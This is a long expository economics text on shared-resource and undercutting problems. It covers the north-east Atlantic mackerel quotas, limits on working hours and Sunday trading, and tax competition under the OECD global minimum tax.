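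Governments can set other terms for who holds quota. When New Zealand introduced its quota system in 1986, Māori groups objected that the Crown was giving away fisheries that an 1840 treaty had guaranteed to them. A settlement in 1992 gave them half of Sealord, a major fishing company, and 20% of the quota for any species that later entered the system. Alaska limits how much halibut quota one person can hold and requires many owners to be on board when their fish come in. These rules kept out large companies more successfully than they kept fishing in small, remote villages. *Fishing Rights and Small Communities* (Carothers, Lew and Sepez, 2010) found that people in those villages were more likely to sell their halibut quota than to buy more.

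### Seven fleets and one stock of mackerel

The examples so far depend on a government that can exclude newcomers and punish cheats, or on two governments that cooperate closely. No such authority manages mackerel in the north-east Atlantic. *North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles* (Jonassen, 2026) lists the coastal states with a claim to the fish as Iceland, the Faroe Islands, Norway, the United Kingdom, Greenland and the European Union. Russia also fishes there, mainly in international waters.

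The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), a scientific body, advises the governments that fish for northeast Atlantic mackerel on how much they can safely catch in total. Each government then sets its own quota. According to ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14* (2025), catches have exceeded the advice by an average of 39% since 2010.

| Year | Advised limit (thousand tonnes) | Sum of declared quotas | Catch |
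|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 551 | 998 | 1,024 |
| 2020 | 922 | 1,091 | 1,032 |
| 2022 | 795 | 1,188 | 1,047 |
| 2024 | 739 | 991 | 898 |
| 2025 | 577 | 761 | 755 (forecast) |

The governments announced their excessive quotas openly and the fleets roughly kept to them, so secret cheating can't explain most of this gap. The trouble came from new entrants and failed bargaining, the same two problems that most often broke up cartels. Iceland caught 363 tonnes of mackerel in 2005 and about 159,000 in 2011, as the fish spread into its waters. The Faroese catch rose from 14,000 tonnes to 122,000 between 2009 and 2011, and Greenland's went from almost nothing to 79,000 tonnes between 2011 and 2014. The established fleets would have had to cut their catches sharply to make room. A large recent catch probably also strengthens a country's claim to a permanent share, which gives every government a reason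 to keep catches high during the talks.

By 2025 the spawning stock had fallen to about 2.7 million tonnes, below the 3.1 million that ICES treats as the critical level for reproduction. Overfishing and a shortage of young fish joining the stock both contributed to the decline. ICES advised a catch limit of 174,357 tonnes for 2026, 70% below its previous advice.

In December 2025 the UK, Norway, Iceland and the Faroe Islands agreed on a mackerel quota without the other parties that fish the stock. The agreement, published in the Scottish Government's *Management of shared fish stocks*, sets a total of 299,010 tonnes for 2026 and gives the four of them 79.45% of it. FiskerForum, a fishing news site, reports that they adjusted the shares in an earlier three-party deal to include Iceland and gave one another some access to their waters. The European Commission complained that nobody had consulted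 the EU and that the total was 72% above the scientific advice, according to The Brussels Times' *EU angry over Atlantic mackerel fishing quotas set without it*.

The extra risk may have been smaller than that 72% suggests. ICES estimated that with a catch of 299,010 tonnes, the deal's total, the stock would have a 57% chance of still being below the critical level in 2027. The chance was 50% under ICES's own advice and 79% if the fleets repeated their 2025 catch. But those estimates are for all countries' catches combined, and the four parties' shares alone came to about 238,000 tonnes. Russia set itself a quota of 67,548 tonnes, which brought the five quotas to 102% of the deal's total, not counting any catch by the EU or Greenland.

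The EU had agreed in December to follow the advice and cut its own catch by 70%, but it abandoned that plan on 30 March 2026. The Peninsula's *EU ups mackerel quotas to match UK despite overfishing concerns* (2026) reports that ministers settled for a 48% cut, in line with the four-party deal, after talks to persuade their neighbours failed. French fishing representatives had complained that the four parties could overfish and still sell their catch in the EU. Matching them removed that disadvantage but put more pressure on the fish that European boats depend on.

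Excluding an offender from ports and services does not have this drawback. New rules against Russia from the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission, to which all these parties belong, took effect in August 2026. They cap Russia's catch in international waters at 1,495 tonnes, according to The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026). If Russian boats exceed the cap, other members' vessels may not refuel them or accept fish from them at sea. The EU, the UK and Iceland also apply the restrictions in their own waters, and their ports will turn away Russian vessels that carry more than the limit, according to Perishable News' *The European Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel* (2026).

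The partial restraint of 2026 seems to have done some good. *Kvoteråd for pelagiske arter 2027* (2026), from Norway's marine research institute, Havforskningsinstituttet, puts the expected 2026 catch at about 400,000 tonnes, more than twice the advised amount but only about half the 2025 catch. The spawning stock is now about 3.2 million tonnes, just above the critical level. The institute's mackerel specialist, Are Salthaug, attributes the improvement to both the smaller catch and a reasonable number of two-year-old fish joining the stock.

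ICES doubled its advised mackerel catch for 2027 to 352,938 tonnes. Strong's *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase* (2026) quotes Ian Gatt, the chair of a Scottish industry group, who thinks the recovery vindicates the countries' decisions on the 2026 catch. In NewsIreland.EU's *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (2026), Jonny Hughes of the Blue Marine Foundation, a conservation charity, largely disagrees. He says governments brought the stock dangerously close to collapse and notes that the new advice is still 11% below current catches. Hughes has the stronger case, because even if every country follows the advice, Salthaug gives a 33% risk that the stock will fall below the critical level again in 2028.

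At the fisheries commission's annual session in November 2026, the head of the Russian delegation said that members had still not fully agreed on how to divide mackerel and similar stocks (Sedova, 2026, *Российская делегация участвует в сессии международной комиссии по рыболовству в Северо-восточной Атлантике*). The four-party deal runs through 2028, after which any member can leave with a year's notice. So far the countries have preserved more of their fleets' short-term income than the advice allowed, leaving the stock with little margin for a bad year. They have also lost the Marine Stewardship Council's sustainability label, which World Fishing attributes to continued overfishing and the poor state of the stock.

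### Why cod is easier to share

Hostile governments can still share a fish stock. In October 2026, Norway and Russia agreed on catch limits for the Barents Sea despite a conflict over access to fishing grounds and ports (Nilsen, 2026, *Norway and Russia agree to increase cod and haddock quotas*). They reached the agreement at the 57th session of their joint commission. They raised the cod limit by 14% to 325,000 tonnes and extended their rules for managing the stock (Sedova, 2026, *Россия и Норвегия определились с общим объемом квот на 2027 год*).

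The two countries agreed in the 1970s to split the cod equally after setting some aside for others. Each year they have to decide only how much to catch, and their interests on that are fairly close. Each also takes such a large part of the catch that it would suffer much of the loss if it ruined the stock. With seven parties, most of that loss falls on the others. The Barents Sea arrangement might come under strain too if the cod moved decisively into one country's waters, as the mackerel did.

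Atlantic yellowfin tuna have a catch limit, but the countries that fish for them failed again in November 2026 to agree on how to divide it. Bylett (2026) notes in *Still no agreement for yellowfin tun allocation* that the catch had exceeded the limit for twelve years in a row. The countries compete for a shared limit as boats did in the Alaskan halibut fishery, but nobody can close the tuna season when the fleet reaches the limit.

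## Do limits on working time protect life outside work?

Halibut crews fished through storms because rivals would have taken the fish if they had waited. Office workers can get into a similar race for promotion. A government can divide a catch into shares, but not a law firm partnership that several lawyers want. Working-time laws instead limit the hours people can spend competing, much as some fishery managers limit days at sea.

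### Why everyone stays late

George Akerlof's *The Economics of Caste and of the Rat Race* (1976) explains how people can end up working harder than any of them would like. In his model, workers share the output of an assembly line, so each wants able colleagues. Nobody can observe ability directly, but abler workers find a fast line less of a strain. The abler workers therefore choose a faster line than they would like in order to keep less able workers away.

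Workers can also use long hours to prove their ability. Suppose an able lawyer is worth $150,000 a year to a firm and an ordinary one $90,000, and firms can't tell them apart. Suppose also, for simplicity, that hours above 40 a week produce nothing. An able lawyer would give up $2,000 a year to avoid each extra weekly hour, and an ordinary lawyer would give up $4,000. Able lawyers can then prove themselves by working 55 hours. An ordinary lawyer could earn $60,000 more by doing the same, but would give up that much to avoid the 15 extra hours, and so gains nothing by passing as able. An able lawyer would give up $30,000 to avoid those hours, so earning $150,000 for 55 hours a week is as good for them as earning $120,000 for 40.

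Suppose a law caps the week at 40 hours. Firms then have to pay everyone the average, which is $138,000 if 80% of the lawyers are able. The able lawyers are $18,000 better off than before and the ordinary ones $48,000. No able lawyer could have achieved this alone, because firms would have assumed that anyone who stopped at 40 hours was an ordinary lawyer and paid them $90,000.

If only 30% of the lawyers are able, the average is $108,000 and the cap costs each able lawyer $12,000. In this example, able lawyers gain only if they make up more than half of all the lawyers. They may also find another expensive way to prove themselves, such as an extra degree, just as fishers with a short season bought bigger engines.

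Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor (1996), in *Rat Race Redux*, found evidence of such a race in two large law firms. Partners share the firm's income, so they want to promote associates (junior lawyers) who will keep working very hard. They judge this partly by the hours an associate has billed to clients. The researchers asked lawyers whether they would use a 5% rise in hourly pay to work less for the same salary, keep their hours and earn more, or work more and earn more still. Some who would otherwise have kept their hours said they would cut them if their colleagues did, and a significant number said they would work longer if their colleagues did.

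More recently, over half of the young associates in a recruiter's survey said they would give up some salary for fewer billable hours, according to Bloomberg Law's *Partners, Associates Have Totally Different Views on Long Hours*. But a firm has a reason not to offer this deal if its competitors don't, because it might attract the people least willing to work hard.

Barlevy and Neal (2017), in *Allocating Effort and Talent in Professional Labor Markets*, think the long hours are useful. In their model, nobody knows at first who would make a good partner, and a firm learns more about new lawyers by giving them more work, so a cap on hours would leave firms with fewer good partners. Barlevy and Neal point out that lawyers who leave the partnership track after about ten years cut their hours significantly, even though their hourly wages often rise.

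That pattern fits a rat race equally well, since someone who has left the race no longer needs to prove anything. The survey answers are more helpful in choosing between the two explanations, because an audition gives associates no obvious reason to want shorter hours only when their colleagues have them too. Both explanations may hold in the same firm, in which case a cap would eliminate some wasted hours and some useful ones.

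### Time off together

People may also work long hours because free time is worth less when everyone they know is at work. *Are the French Happy with the 35-Hours Workweek?* (Estevão and Sá, 2006) presents a model of this.

Suppose an extra day's work each week pays $150. A free day is worth $200 to workers whose friends are free too, but only $100 to those whose friends are working. Each person therefore prefers to work if everyone else works, and to take the day off if everyone else does. Either pattern can last, but everyone is $50 a week better off when they all take the day off. A cap on working days can move people from working to taking the day off, and once they have moved, nobody wants to break the cap.

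But suppose 20 workers out of 100 have debts to pay, and value even a shared free day at only $120. The cap still benefits the other 80 by $50 a week each, but it costs these 20 workers $30 each. The group gains $3,400 a week in total, but the 20 are worse off unless somebody compensates them, so they have a reason to look for a second job.

### Bans, premiums and opt-outs

Britain's Factories Act of 1847, usually called the Ten Hours Act, limited the working day in textile mills to ten hours for women and for young people aged 13 to 18. Some mill owners responded by working them in relays, with staggered starts and breaks, so that an inspector couldn't easily tell how long anyone had worked. In 1850 Parliament required these workers' whole day to fall between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m., or between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m., so an inspector could prove a violation just by finding women at the looms at eight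 in the evening. In return, it allowed mills an extra half-hour of work on most days.

The US Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 requires employers to pay covered workers at least one and a half times their regular rate for hours above 40 a week, but it doesn't cap adults' hours. Employers can sometimes offset this premium by lowering the basic rate. Suppose an employer and a worker would have settled on 50 hours for $1,000. With the premium, 50 hours cost as much as 55 at the basic rate, so lowering that rate from $20 to $18.18 leaves hours and pay unchanged. Minimum wages prevent this for the lowest-paid workers. The act also exempts many managers and professionals, including lawyers, who may be most exposed to a rat race.

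The European Union's Working Time Directive limits the average working week to 48 hours, including overtime, but governments may let individual workers opt out. Britain used the opt-out widely while it was a member. An opt-out solves the problem of the 20 workers in debt, but it would defeat the cap in the law-firm example. Able lawyers would sign it to prove themselves, and firms would soon assume that anyone who refused was an ordinary lawyer.

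### France's shorter weeks

In February 1982 France cut its standard week from 40 hours to 39 to encourage employers to spread the work over more people. Crépon and Kramarz (2000), in *Employed 40 Hours or Not-Employed 39*, compared people who had been working exactly 40 hours with similar people who were already working 36 to 39. They estimated that between 2% and 4% of the affected workers lost their jobs because of the cut.

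Pay seems to be the main reason for the job losses. More than 90% of workers kept the same monthly pay, so an hour of their work became about 2.6% more expensive. Workers on the minimum wage lost their jobs most often. The government had raised the minimum wage by 5% a few months earlier, and the law guaranteed the old monthly pay only to those already employed. A firm could therefore save money by replacing these workers with new ones paid for 39 hours. Because some of the lost jobs went to other people, the estimate is weak evidence about total employment.

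France went further in 1998 with a law that reduced the standard week from 39 hours to 35, starting in 2000 for firms with more than 20 employees and in 2002 for smaller ones. Estevão and Sá used the later start for smaller firms to compare their workers with those in large firms. In large firms, more people took second jobs or moved to small firms, and hourly wages rose. Large firms also replaced some of their workers with lower-paid people who had been unemployed, and the overall effect on employment was not significant. Estevão and Sá also cite a study by Crépon, Leclair and Roux, who found that employment grew 9.9% more in firms that adopted the 35-hour week than in firms that kept the 39-hour week. The government was cutting social security contributions to help firms switch, so the shorter week may explain only part of the difference.

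Estevão and Sá conclude that the law probably made workers worse off. In European opinion surveys, those affected became less satisfied with their hours. Workers' second jobs are weaker evidence of harm, because in Estevão and Sá's model, a small cut in everyone's hours can benefit everyone even though each person would privately like to work more. This can happen if each person's free time makes other people's more enjoyable.

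Paris School of Economics' *Do you know this figure?* reports the opposite effect on wellbeing. Using small firms for comparison, it estimates that the 35-hour week raised satisfaction with work by 0.1 points on a scale from 1 to 6, about as much as a promotion does. Satisfaction with work differs from satisfaction with hours, and Estevão and Sá's employment data end in 2000, when the shift to a 35-hour week had only just begun. Neither result is evidence of a large change in happiness.

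The averages probably hide differences between workers who gained and workers who lost. In 1997, 20% of French workers wanted longer hours and more income, according to figures cited by Estevão and Sá. After the reform, most employees on a 35-hour week said their quality of life had improved, but some, mostly lower-paid and less skilled, suffered from irregular schedules, harder work and slower pay growth.

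France's 35-hour law did preserve free time, but many firms did this by giving staff extra days off rather than shortening the week. Overtime begins at 35 hours under the law, and French employees still worked roughly 40 hours in the weeks when they weren't on holiday (Fortune, 2014).

Portugal cut its standard week from 44 hours to 40 in 1996. Workers became more satisfied, according to the Paris School of Economics. But employment and output fell in the firms that had to make the change, probably because monthly salaries stayed the same, so hourly costs rose. Cutting hours without cutting pay therefore seems to benefit most workers who keep their jobs, partly at the expense of those who don't.

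### What happened to Sunday

Satisfaction surveys don't measure how people use protected time. Sunday trading laws offer a more direct test, because they kept one day a week clear and many American states later repealed them.

Gruber and Hungerman (2006), in *The Church vs. the Mall*, studied 16 states where they could date the end of a general ban on Sunday retailing. The Supreme Court had upheld such bans in 1961 but left room to challenge laws that drew arbitrary lines, as many did. Arkansas, for example, allowed shops to sell film and flashbulbs on Sunday, but not cameras. States repealed their laws in different years and for very different reasons, so Gruber and Hungerman could compare changes in churchgoing in states that had just repealed their laws with changes elsewhere.

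Church attendance among Catholics and Protestants fell by about 5% on the survey's nine-step scale. The share who went every week fell by 3.5 percentage points, or about 15%, while more people went only a few times a year. The share who never went did not change, so regular churchgoers seem to have gone less often rather than stopped going.

The researchers found no sign that religion was already declining in these states in the two years before repeal, which matters because such a decline could have made repeal easier. The estimated effect also grew when they allowed each state its own trend. Membership of other groups, such as sports and political clubs, didn't fall, so people weren't simply withdrawing from social life.

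The evidence on giving is mixed. Household surveys suggest that religious donations fell by $109 a year, about a quarter of the average. But the surveys covered only three states that repealed their laws, and the result isn't statistically significant when the researchers allow for similarities among people in the same state. Records from four large Protestant denominations cover many more repeals and show a smaller but clearer effect, a 6.3% fall in church spending per member.

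Gruber and Hungerman also followed people who were aged 14 to 21 in 1979. After repeal, heavy drinking rose among those who had attended church in 1979 relative to those who hadn't, closing about half the gap between the two groups. Churchgoers' marijuana and cocaine use also rose relative to the others'. If repeal had simply made alcohol easier to buy, people who never went to church should have drunk more too.

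A later study, *Deaths of Despair and the Decline of American Religion* (Giles, Hungerman and Oostrom, 2023), links repeal to about two more deaths a year per 100,000 middle-aged people from suicide, drug poisoning and alcoholic liver disease. The rate of such deaths among white Americans aged 45 to 64 was 38.5 in 1996. Less churchgoing is a plausible cause, but this link is less secure than the one between repeal and attendance. The estimated fall in weekly attendance for this age group was 9 percentage points, but the margin of error includes zero.

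When the shops opened on Sundays, people could still attend church, but some had to work and others had something else to do. Yet Gruber and Hungerman found no change in the total hours worked by the younger group they followed, perhaps because people who started working on Sundays worked less on other days. The laws may therefore have protected a shared day off more than the amount of free time. The difference matters to people whose congregation meets on Sunday, because a day off during the week doesn't help them attend.

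It is harder to say whether people were better off with the laws. Someone who used to go to church out of boredom and now goes shopping has gained from repeal. Gruber and Hungerman see little reason to restrict commerce on particular days unless churchgoing also benefits other people. It may, since voter turnout fell by about one percentage point after repeal. The laws also hurt people who got nothing in return, such as Jewish shopkeepers who closed on Saturday for their own sabbath and then had to close again on Sunday.

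### Supermarkets as post offices

European countries have recently both tightened and loosened limits on Sunday trading. Hungary banned Sunday trading in 2015 and repealed the ban the next year because it was so unpopular (Gera, *Most stores shut in Poland as Sunday trade ban takes effect*). Poland introduced its ban in 2018, after a campaign by the Solidarity trade union and the Catholic Church. The coalition that took power in December 2023 had promised to end the ban, and Euronews (2024) describes a bill to ease the restrictions. The EU's Working Time Directive guarantees a weekly rest period but doesn't specify the day. Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions, reports that Sunday work has generally spread, particularly in shops and leisure.

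Poland's law exempts post offices, petrol stations, florists and cafes, among others, so some supermarkets began handling parcels and opened on Sunday as post offices. Parliament closed this loophole in 2022 by requiring such shops to earn at least 40% of their revenue from postal services. German authorities made even an unmanned shop close on Sunday, according to CNE.news' *Germany closes an unmanned shop on Sunday*. That is easier to understand if the aim is a day on which hardly anyone shops than if it is to protect shop workers.

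Limits on weekly hours are easier to evade because long hours are less visible than an open shop. A salaried employee can answer emails at home, and a firm that must pay a premium for overtime may not record it. As with fishing quotas, regulators can enforce these limits only on what gets recorded. In 2019 the EU's highest court ruled that member states must make employers measure each worker's daily hours. Firms can also hire people as independent contractors, whom most working-time rules don't cover. Genuinely self-employed people may value the freedom, but a cap on employees' hours gives them little protection if their rivals for the same work keep working long hours.

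Foreign competition also makes the limits harder to keep. If monthly pay stays the same, a cut from 39 hours to 35 raises the cost of an hour's work by 11%, though employers can offset this if people get more done per hour. A shop that closes on Sunday loses some customers to online shops, but most of its local rivals are closed too. A factory, however, may lose orders to factories in countries with longer hours, so governments also compete over these rules.

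Employers sometimes exaggerate this danger. In 1837 the economist Nassau Senior argued that British cotton mills made their entire net profit in the last hour of the day. After 1847 much of the mills' workforce worked over an hour less each day, and the industry still grew for decades. The argument continues to influence governments. Starting in 2018, South Korea cut its maximum working week in stages from 68 hours to 52. In 2025, after chipmakers complained that the cap put their research at a disadvantage to foreign rivals, the labour ministry let them apply for exemptions lasting six months instead of three.

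Other governments loosened their rules in 2025. Greece's parliament voted in October to allow 13-hour days with a single employer on up to 37 days a year. The law lets workers refuse, but this protects them only if refusing doesn't count against them. The United States kept its overtime premium but gave workers a temporary tax deduction on it, which makes long hours more attractive.

In September 2025, Spain's parliament rejected a bill to shorten the standard week from 40 hours to 37.5. In Chile, a 2023 law cut the standard week from 44 hours to 42 in April 2026 and is due to cut it to 40 in 2028, with no cut in pay. The gradual timetable gives firms some time to raise productivity before each step, whereas the French decree of 1982 took effect about two weeks after the government issued it.

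## Can governments stop undercutting one another on tax and regulation?

Governments that compete for factories can offer lower taxes and looser rules, and can allow longer working hours. The revenue they give up might have paid for things that don't help a country compete, such as care for people who can't work. In 2024 some governments began applying a global minimum tax designed to work even if other countries refused to join.

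### Two countries and a mobile tax base

Suppose companies in each of two countries earn $100 billion a year, and each country taxes them at 30%, which raises $30 billion. In each country, companies can move $60 billion of that profit to wherever the rate is lower, while the other $40 billion has to stay. If one country cuts its rate to 20%, it taxes its own $100 billion plus $60 billion from its neighbour, and collects $32 billion. The neighbour's revenue falls to $12 billion. Matching the cut would raise that to $20 billion, so the neighbour matches it. Each country then collects $10 billion a year less than before either cut its rate.

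Either country could now gain by cutting its rate to 15%, and then lower still, but the cuts would stop before zero. At 7.5%, a country that attracted all the mobile profit would raise only $12 billion, which it could also raise by charging 30% to the companies that can't leave.

Small countries gain more from a low rate. Suppose a country with $10 billion of profit cuts its rate from 30% to 10% and attracts $60 billion from a neighbour that had $100 billion. Its revenue rises from $3 billion to $7 billion, while the neighbour's falls from $30 billion to $12 billion. The neighbour won't match the cut, because a 10% rate would raise only $10 billion even if all its profit came back. Together they have lost $14 billion a year, but the small country would refuse to return to the old rates unless someone paid it at least $4 billion a year.

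Corporate tax rates have fallen a long way. The Tax Foundation, an American think tank, puts the average statutory rate at 40.18% in 1980 and 23.58% in 2025. Figures from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, cover fewer places and show the average falling from 28.0% in 2000 to 21.7% in 2019, then only to 21.2% in 2025. That year, 11 jurisdictions still had no corporate tax or a zero rate. Fair Tax Mark's *Corporate income tax contribution across the world is the highest this century* counts four jurisdictions that raised their rates in 2025 and three that cut them.

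Corporate tax rates have fallen, but the tax's average share of all tax revenue rose from 12.3% in 2000 to 17.3% in 2023, according to OECD figures in Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tax revenue*. Profits grew, and many governments removed deductions when they cut their rates. The two-country example holds total profit fixed, so it probably exaggerates the damage.

Companies can also move profit without moving a factory. For example, a subsidiary in a low-tax country might own a patent and charge the company's subsidiaries in high-tax countries royalties for using it, which shifts their profits to the low-tax country. In *The Missing Profits of Nations*, Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman (2022) found that in several low-tax countries, foreign multinationals' subsidiaries were about ten times as profitable as local firms. They used this difference to estimate that multinationals shift 36% of their profits to tax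 havens.

The Tax Foundation objects that an earlier version of the study confused ordinary tax competition between developed countries with evasion through rogue ones. The distinction affects who is to blame, but a high-tax country loses the revenue either way. More seriously, some of these subsidiaries may really do unusually profitable work, in which case 36% is too high. The problem may also be shrinking. Regfollower cites OECD data in which median profit per employee in investment hubs, through which multinationals route much of their investment, was 18.1% lower than in 2017.

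### The case for letting governments compete

Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan argued in *The Power to Tax* (1980) that tax competition protects citizens. They assumed that elections restrain governments only weakly, so a government will raise as much revenue as it can and spend part of it on itself. If people and capital can leave, the government has to tax them less. On this view, an agreement between governments to keep taxes up harms citizens in the same way that a cartel's agreement to keep prices up harms buyers.

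The strength of this argument depends on how governments spend the money. In the two-country example, an agreement to raise the tax rate from 20% back to 30% would transfer $10 billion a year from companies to each government. If a government wasted $4 billion of it, residents would get services worth $6 billion, and companies would have $10 billion less to invest or pay out. Wallace Oates tested the theory in *Searching for Leviathan* (1985) by checking whether government was smaller where more local authorities competed, and found little evidence that it was.

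Competition is also a poor way to remove only waste. A mobile company has some reason to pay for the roads and courts it uses. It has no such reason to pay for the care of someone with a severe disability or for an official's second car, and it can avoid paying for both by leaving. So even if Brennan and Buchanan were right about governments, competition would cut spending on costly values along with the waste.

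### Do rules race down or up?

The American lawyer William Cary made a similar complaint about company law in 1974. A company can choose any state as its legal home, and Delaware earns large fees from the many that choose it. Cary thought Delaware attracted them with laws that favoured managers over shareholders. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in a company whose state had laws that were bad for shareholders, so managers had good reason to choose a state with better ones.

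The evidence of undercutting is better for labour standards. *A Race to the Bottom in Labor Standards?* (Davies and Vadlamannati, 2013) studied 135 countries between 1985 and 2002 and found that governments tended to weaken workers' rights when competing countries did. The effect was stronger for enforcement than for written law, so a country may keep its labour laws but enforce them less. Konisky (2007) found that American states also reacted to their competitors when enforcing pollution laws, but they followed them towards stricter enforcement as well as laxer.

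Strict rules can also spread. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect. Federal law let California set tighter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the country, and carmakers needed to keep selling there. In 1990 Congress tightened the national limits to roughly California's level, and California then tightened its own again. German carmakers, which already built cleaner cars for the American market, supported strict limits in Europe too, partly because those limits would cost their French and Italian rivals more.

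Whether a company can avoid a rule by moving depends mainly on whether the rule covers the goods it sells or the way it makes them. A limit on exhaust applies to every car sold in California, wherever it was built, so moving the factory doesn't help. A limit on factory smoke applies only where the factory stands, so the owner can avoid it by moving. The same is true of most rules on working hours, wages and safety.

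Governments can sometimes enforce rules about production by restricting sales. A 2023 European Union law bars the sale of coffee, cocoa and several other goods produced on recently deforested land, which could protect the rare bird on Alexander's coffee plantation. But the EU has postponed the law more than once, and regulators can inspect a car's exhaust far more easily than they can trace where a sack of coffee was grown.

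The California effect also depends on a large market whose voters already want the strict rule, and sometimes on a higher government's permission. In June 2025 Congress revoked the federal waiver for California's plan to end sales of new petrol cars by 2035.

### How the minimum tax works

A company can avoid corporate tax by moving its profits, just as it can avoid a rule about factories by moving its factories. The global minimum tax ties taxation to things that are harder to move, such as the company's headquarters and its staff in other countries. The OECD's *Minimum Tax Implementation Handbook (Pillar Two)* (2023) describes the rules, which more than 135 jurisdictions agreed to in outline in 2021.

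The GloBE rules cover multinational groups with revenue of at least €750 million in two of the previous four years. According to the OECD's *FAQs on model GloBE rules* (2025), these groups account for over 90% of the global corporate tax base. Pension funds, charities and government bodies are exempt, and so are a group's very small operations in any one country.

A covered group adds up its profits and taxes separately for each country. If its effective rate in a country is below 15%, it owes a top-up tax on its profit there, after subtracting an allowance for real activity from that profit. In the long run, this allowance will be 5% of payroll plus 5% of the value of tangible assets such as buildings and machines.

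Take a subsidiary that earns €100 million and pays €5 million in tax, an effective rate of 5%. It has a payroll of €40 million and tangible assets worth €60 million, so its allowance is €2 million plus €3 million. The top-up is

(15% − 5%) × (€100m − €5m) = €9.5m.

The subsidiary's total tax is then €14.5 million. The allowance is more generous during a ten-year transition. It started at 10% of payroll and 8% of assets, which would have reduced the top-up here to about €9.1 million.

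The country where the subsidiary earned the profit has the first right to the €9.5 million, which it can collect through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the country of the group's parent company can collect the money under the income inclusion rule. If that country doesn't either, the right generally passes to the next company down the chain of ownership whose country applies the rule. If none of these countries collects it, the undertaxed profits rule lets other countries where the group operates do so, for example by denying some of the group's usual deductions. They divide the amount according to each one's share of the group's employees and tangible assets.

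| Who applies the rules | Subsidiary's country collects | Parent's country collects | Other countries collect | Group pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | €5m | €0 | €0 | €5m |
| The subsidiary's country | €14.5m | €0 | €0 | €14.5m |
| The parent's country, but not the subsidiary's | €5m | €9.5m | €0 | €14.5m |
| Only other countries where the group operates | €5m | €0 | €9.5m | €14.5m |

The low-tax country might well prefer that nobody had adopted the rules. But once enough others have, the group pays €14.5 million whatever the low-tax country does. Staying out therefore no longer lowers the group's bill, and €9.5 million a year goes to foreign treasuries instead of the country's own. If the parent company's home country stays out, it also gives up revenue that others can collect. No country has to adopt the rules, and the OECD expects a "critical mass" of adopters to be enough.

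This design deals with two problems that trouble other agreements. Outsiders broke up many cartels by undercutting them, but here the members can tax away most of the advantage an outsider offers. Punishing a breach is often expensive, as it would be for Alexander's fish farmers or for a country that puts tariffs on outsiders, which raises prices for its own buyers. But a country that applies the parent-country rule collects tax revenue by doing so.

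Countries can still compete a lot above the floor. In the first example, two countries that could not go below 15% would probably both end up at that rate, raising $15 billion each. That is twice what they would raise at 7.5%, but half of what they raised at first.

### From low rates to credits

A government can also charge 15% and give some of the money back. Under the minimum tax, an ordinary tax credit reduces the tax a company has paid, so it tends to increase the top-up. But the rules treat a credit as income, rather than as a reduction in tax, if the government must pay any unused part in cash within four years.

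Suppose the subsidiary's country raises its tax to €15 million and gives the subsidiary a €10 million refundable credit for research. The minimum tax rules count the credit as income, so the subsidiary's tax rate is €15 million on €110 million, or 13.6%, and the top-up is about €1.4 million. Including the top-up, the subsidiary pays €6.4 million after the credit, less than half of what it would pay if the government had left its tax at €5 million.

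Ireland has made this kind of credit more generous. It raised its research credit from 25% of a company's spending to 30% when the minimum tax began in 2024, and then to 35% for 2026.

In January 2026 the countries behind the minimum tax also relaxed its treatment of other incentives. Their agreement, set out in the OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2026), lets companies count some incentives as tax paid if the incentives depend on a company's spending or physical production. The usual limit is 5.5% of payroll or of the yearly depreciation of tangible assets, whichever is greater. For the original subsidiary, the limit would be €2.2 million. If qualifying incentives had cut its tax by at least that much, its effective rate would count as 7.2% and the top-up would fall from €9.5 million to about €7.4 million.

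Competition through tax credits is probably less harmful than competition for paper profits, because a company has to hire researchers or build something to qualify. Some of that research may benefit other people. But governments can still bid against one another until most of the gain goes to the company. Richer countries may have an advantage, since refundable credits, unlike low tax rates, require governments to pay out cash.

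### The American exemption

The United States had taxed its multinationals' foreign profits under its own minimum tax since 2018, and objected to other countries taxing them too. American officials particularly disliked the backstop, because foreign governments could use it to tax an American company's domestic profits if research credits lowered its US tax rate below 15%. In January 2025 President Trump declared that earlier American commitments to the deal had no force. In May the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have raised taxes on investors from countries that applied the backstop.

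The G7, which consists of large rich democracies, agreed in June to exempt American corporate groups, and Congress dropped the retaliatory tax. The wider body of more than 140 countries accepted a version of the exemption in January 2026, and the British government described the result as delivering on the G7's statement, according to Regfollower. Under this "side-by-side" arrangement, corporate groups whose top parent company is in a country with an approved tax system can opt out of both the parent-country rule and the backstop. Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax*, a legal analysis from early 2026, notes that only the United States had an approved system at the time.

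The American system is looser in that it pools a company's foreign profits, so high taxes in one country can make up for low taxes in another. An American group that earns €100 million where it pays 5% and another €100 million where it pays 25% has paid 15% on average, and might owe nothing more. Under the global rules, it could owe the full €9.5 million for the first country.

Domestic top-up taxes still apply to American groups, so whether the low-tax country collects them now matters much more. If it doesn't, it can again offer American companies a lower tax bill. It can't exempt only American companies, because the agreement recognises only top-up taxes that treat all covered groups alike. A country that hosts mainly European companies therefore still has good reason to adopt the tax, but one that hosts mainly American companies may do better without it. Wolters Kluwer also says the case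 for joining may be weaker than before.

The design worked on small holdouts because they had little to threaten other governments with, whereas the United States had a market and a financial system that those governments were unwilling to put at risk.

### What the tax has raised

More than 60 countries and territories had adopted the global minimum tax by July 2026, according to Reuters' *OECD says global minimum tax boosted revenue, not job losses*. The OECD estimates that the tax raised between €79 billion and €109 billion in 2024, its first year, or 2.4% to 3.4% of the world's corporate tax revenue. *MNE responses to the global minimum tax*, the study behind this estimate, compares multinationals just above the tax's €750 million threshold with those just below it, before and after the tax began. Effective tax rates rose for those above the threshold relative to those below it, with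 no clear effect on investment or jobs. Multinationals barely above the threshold may not behave like the largest ones, which earn much of the profit, so the worldwide revenue estimate is less certain than the rise in rates.

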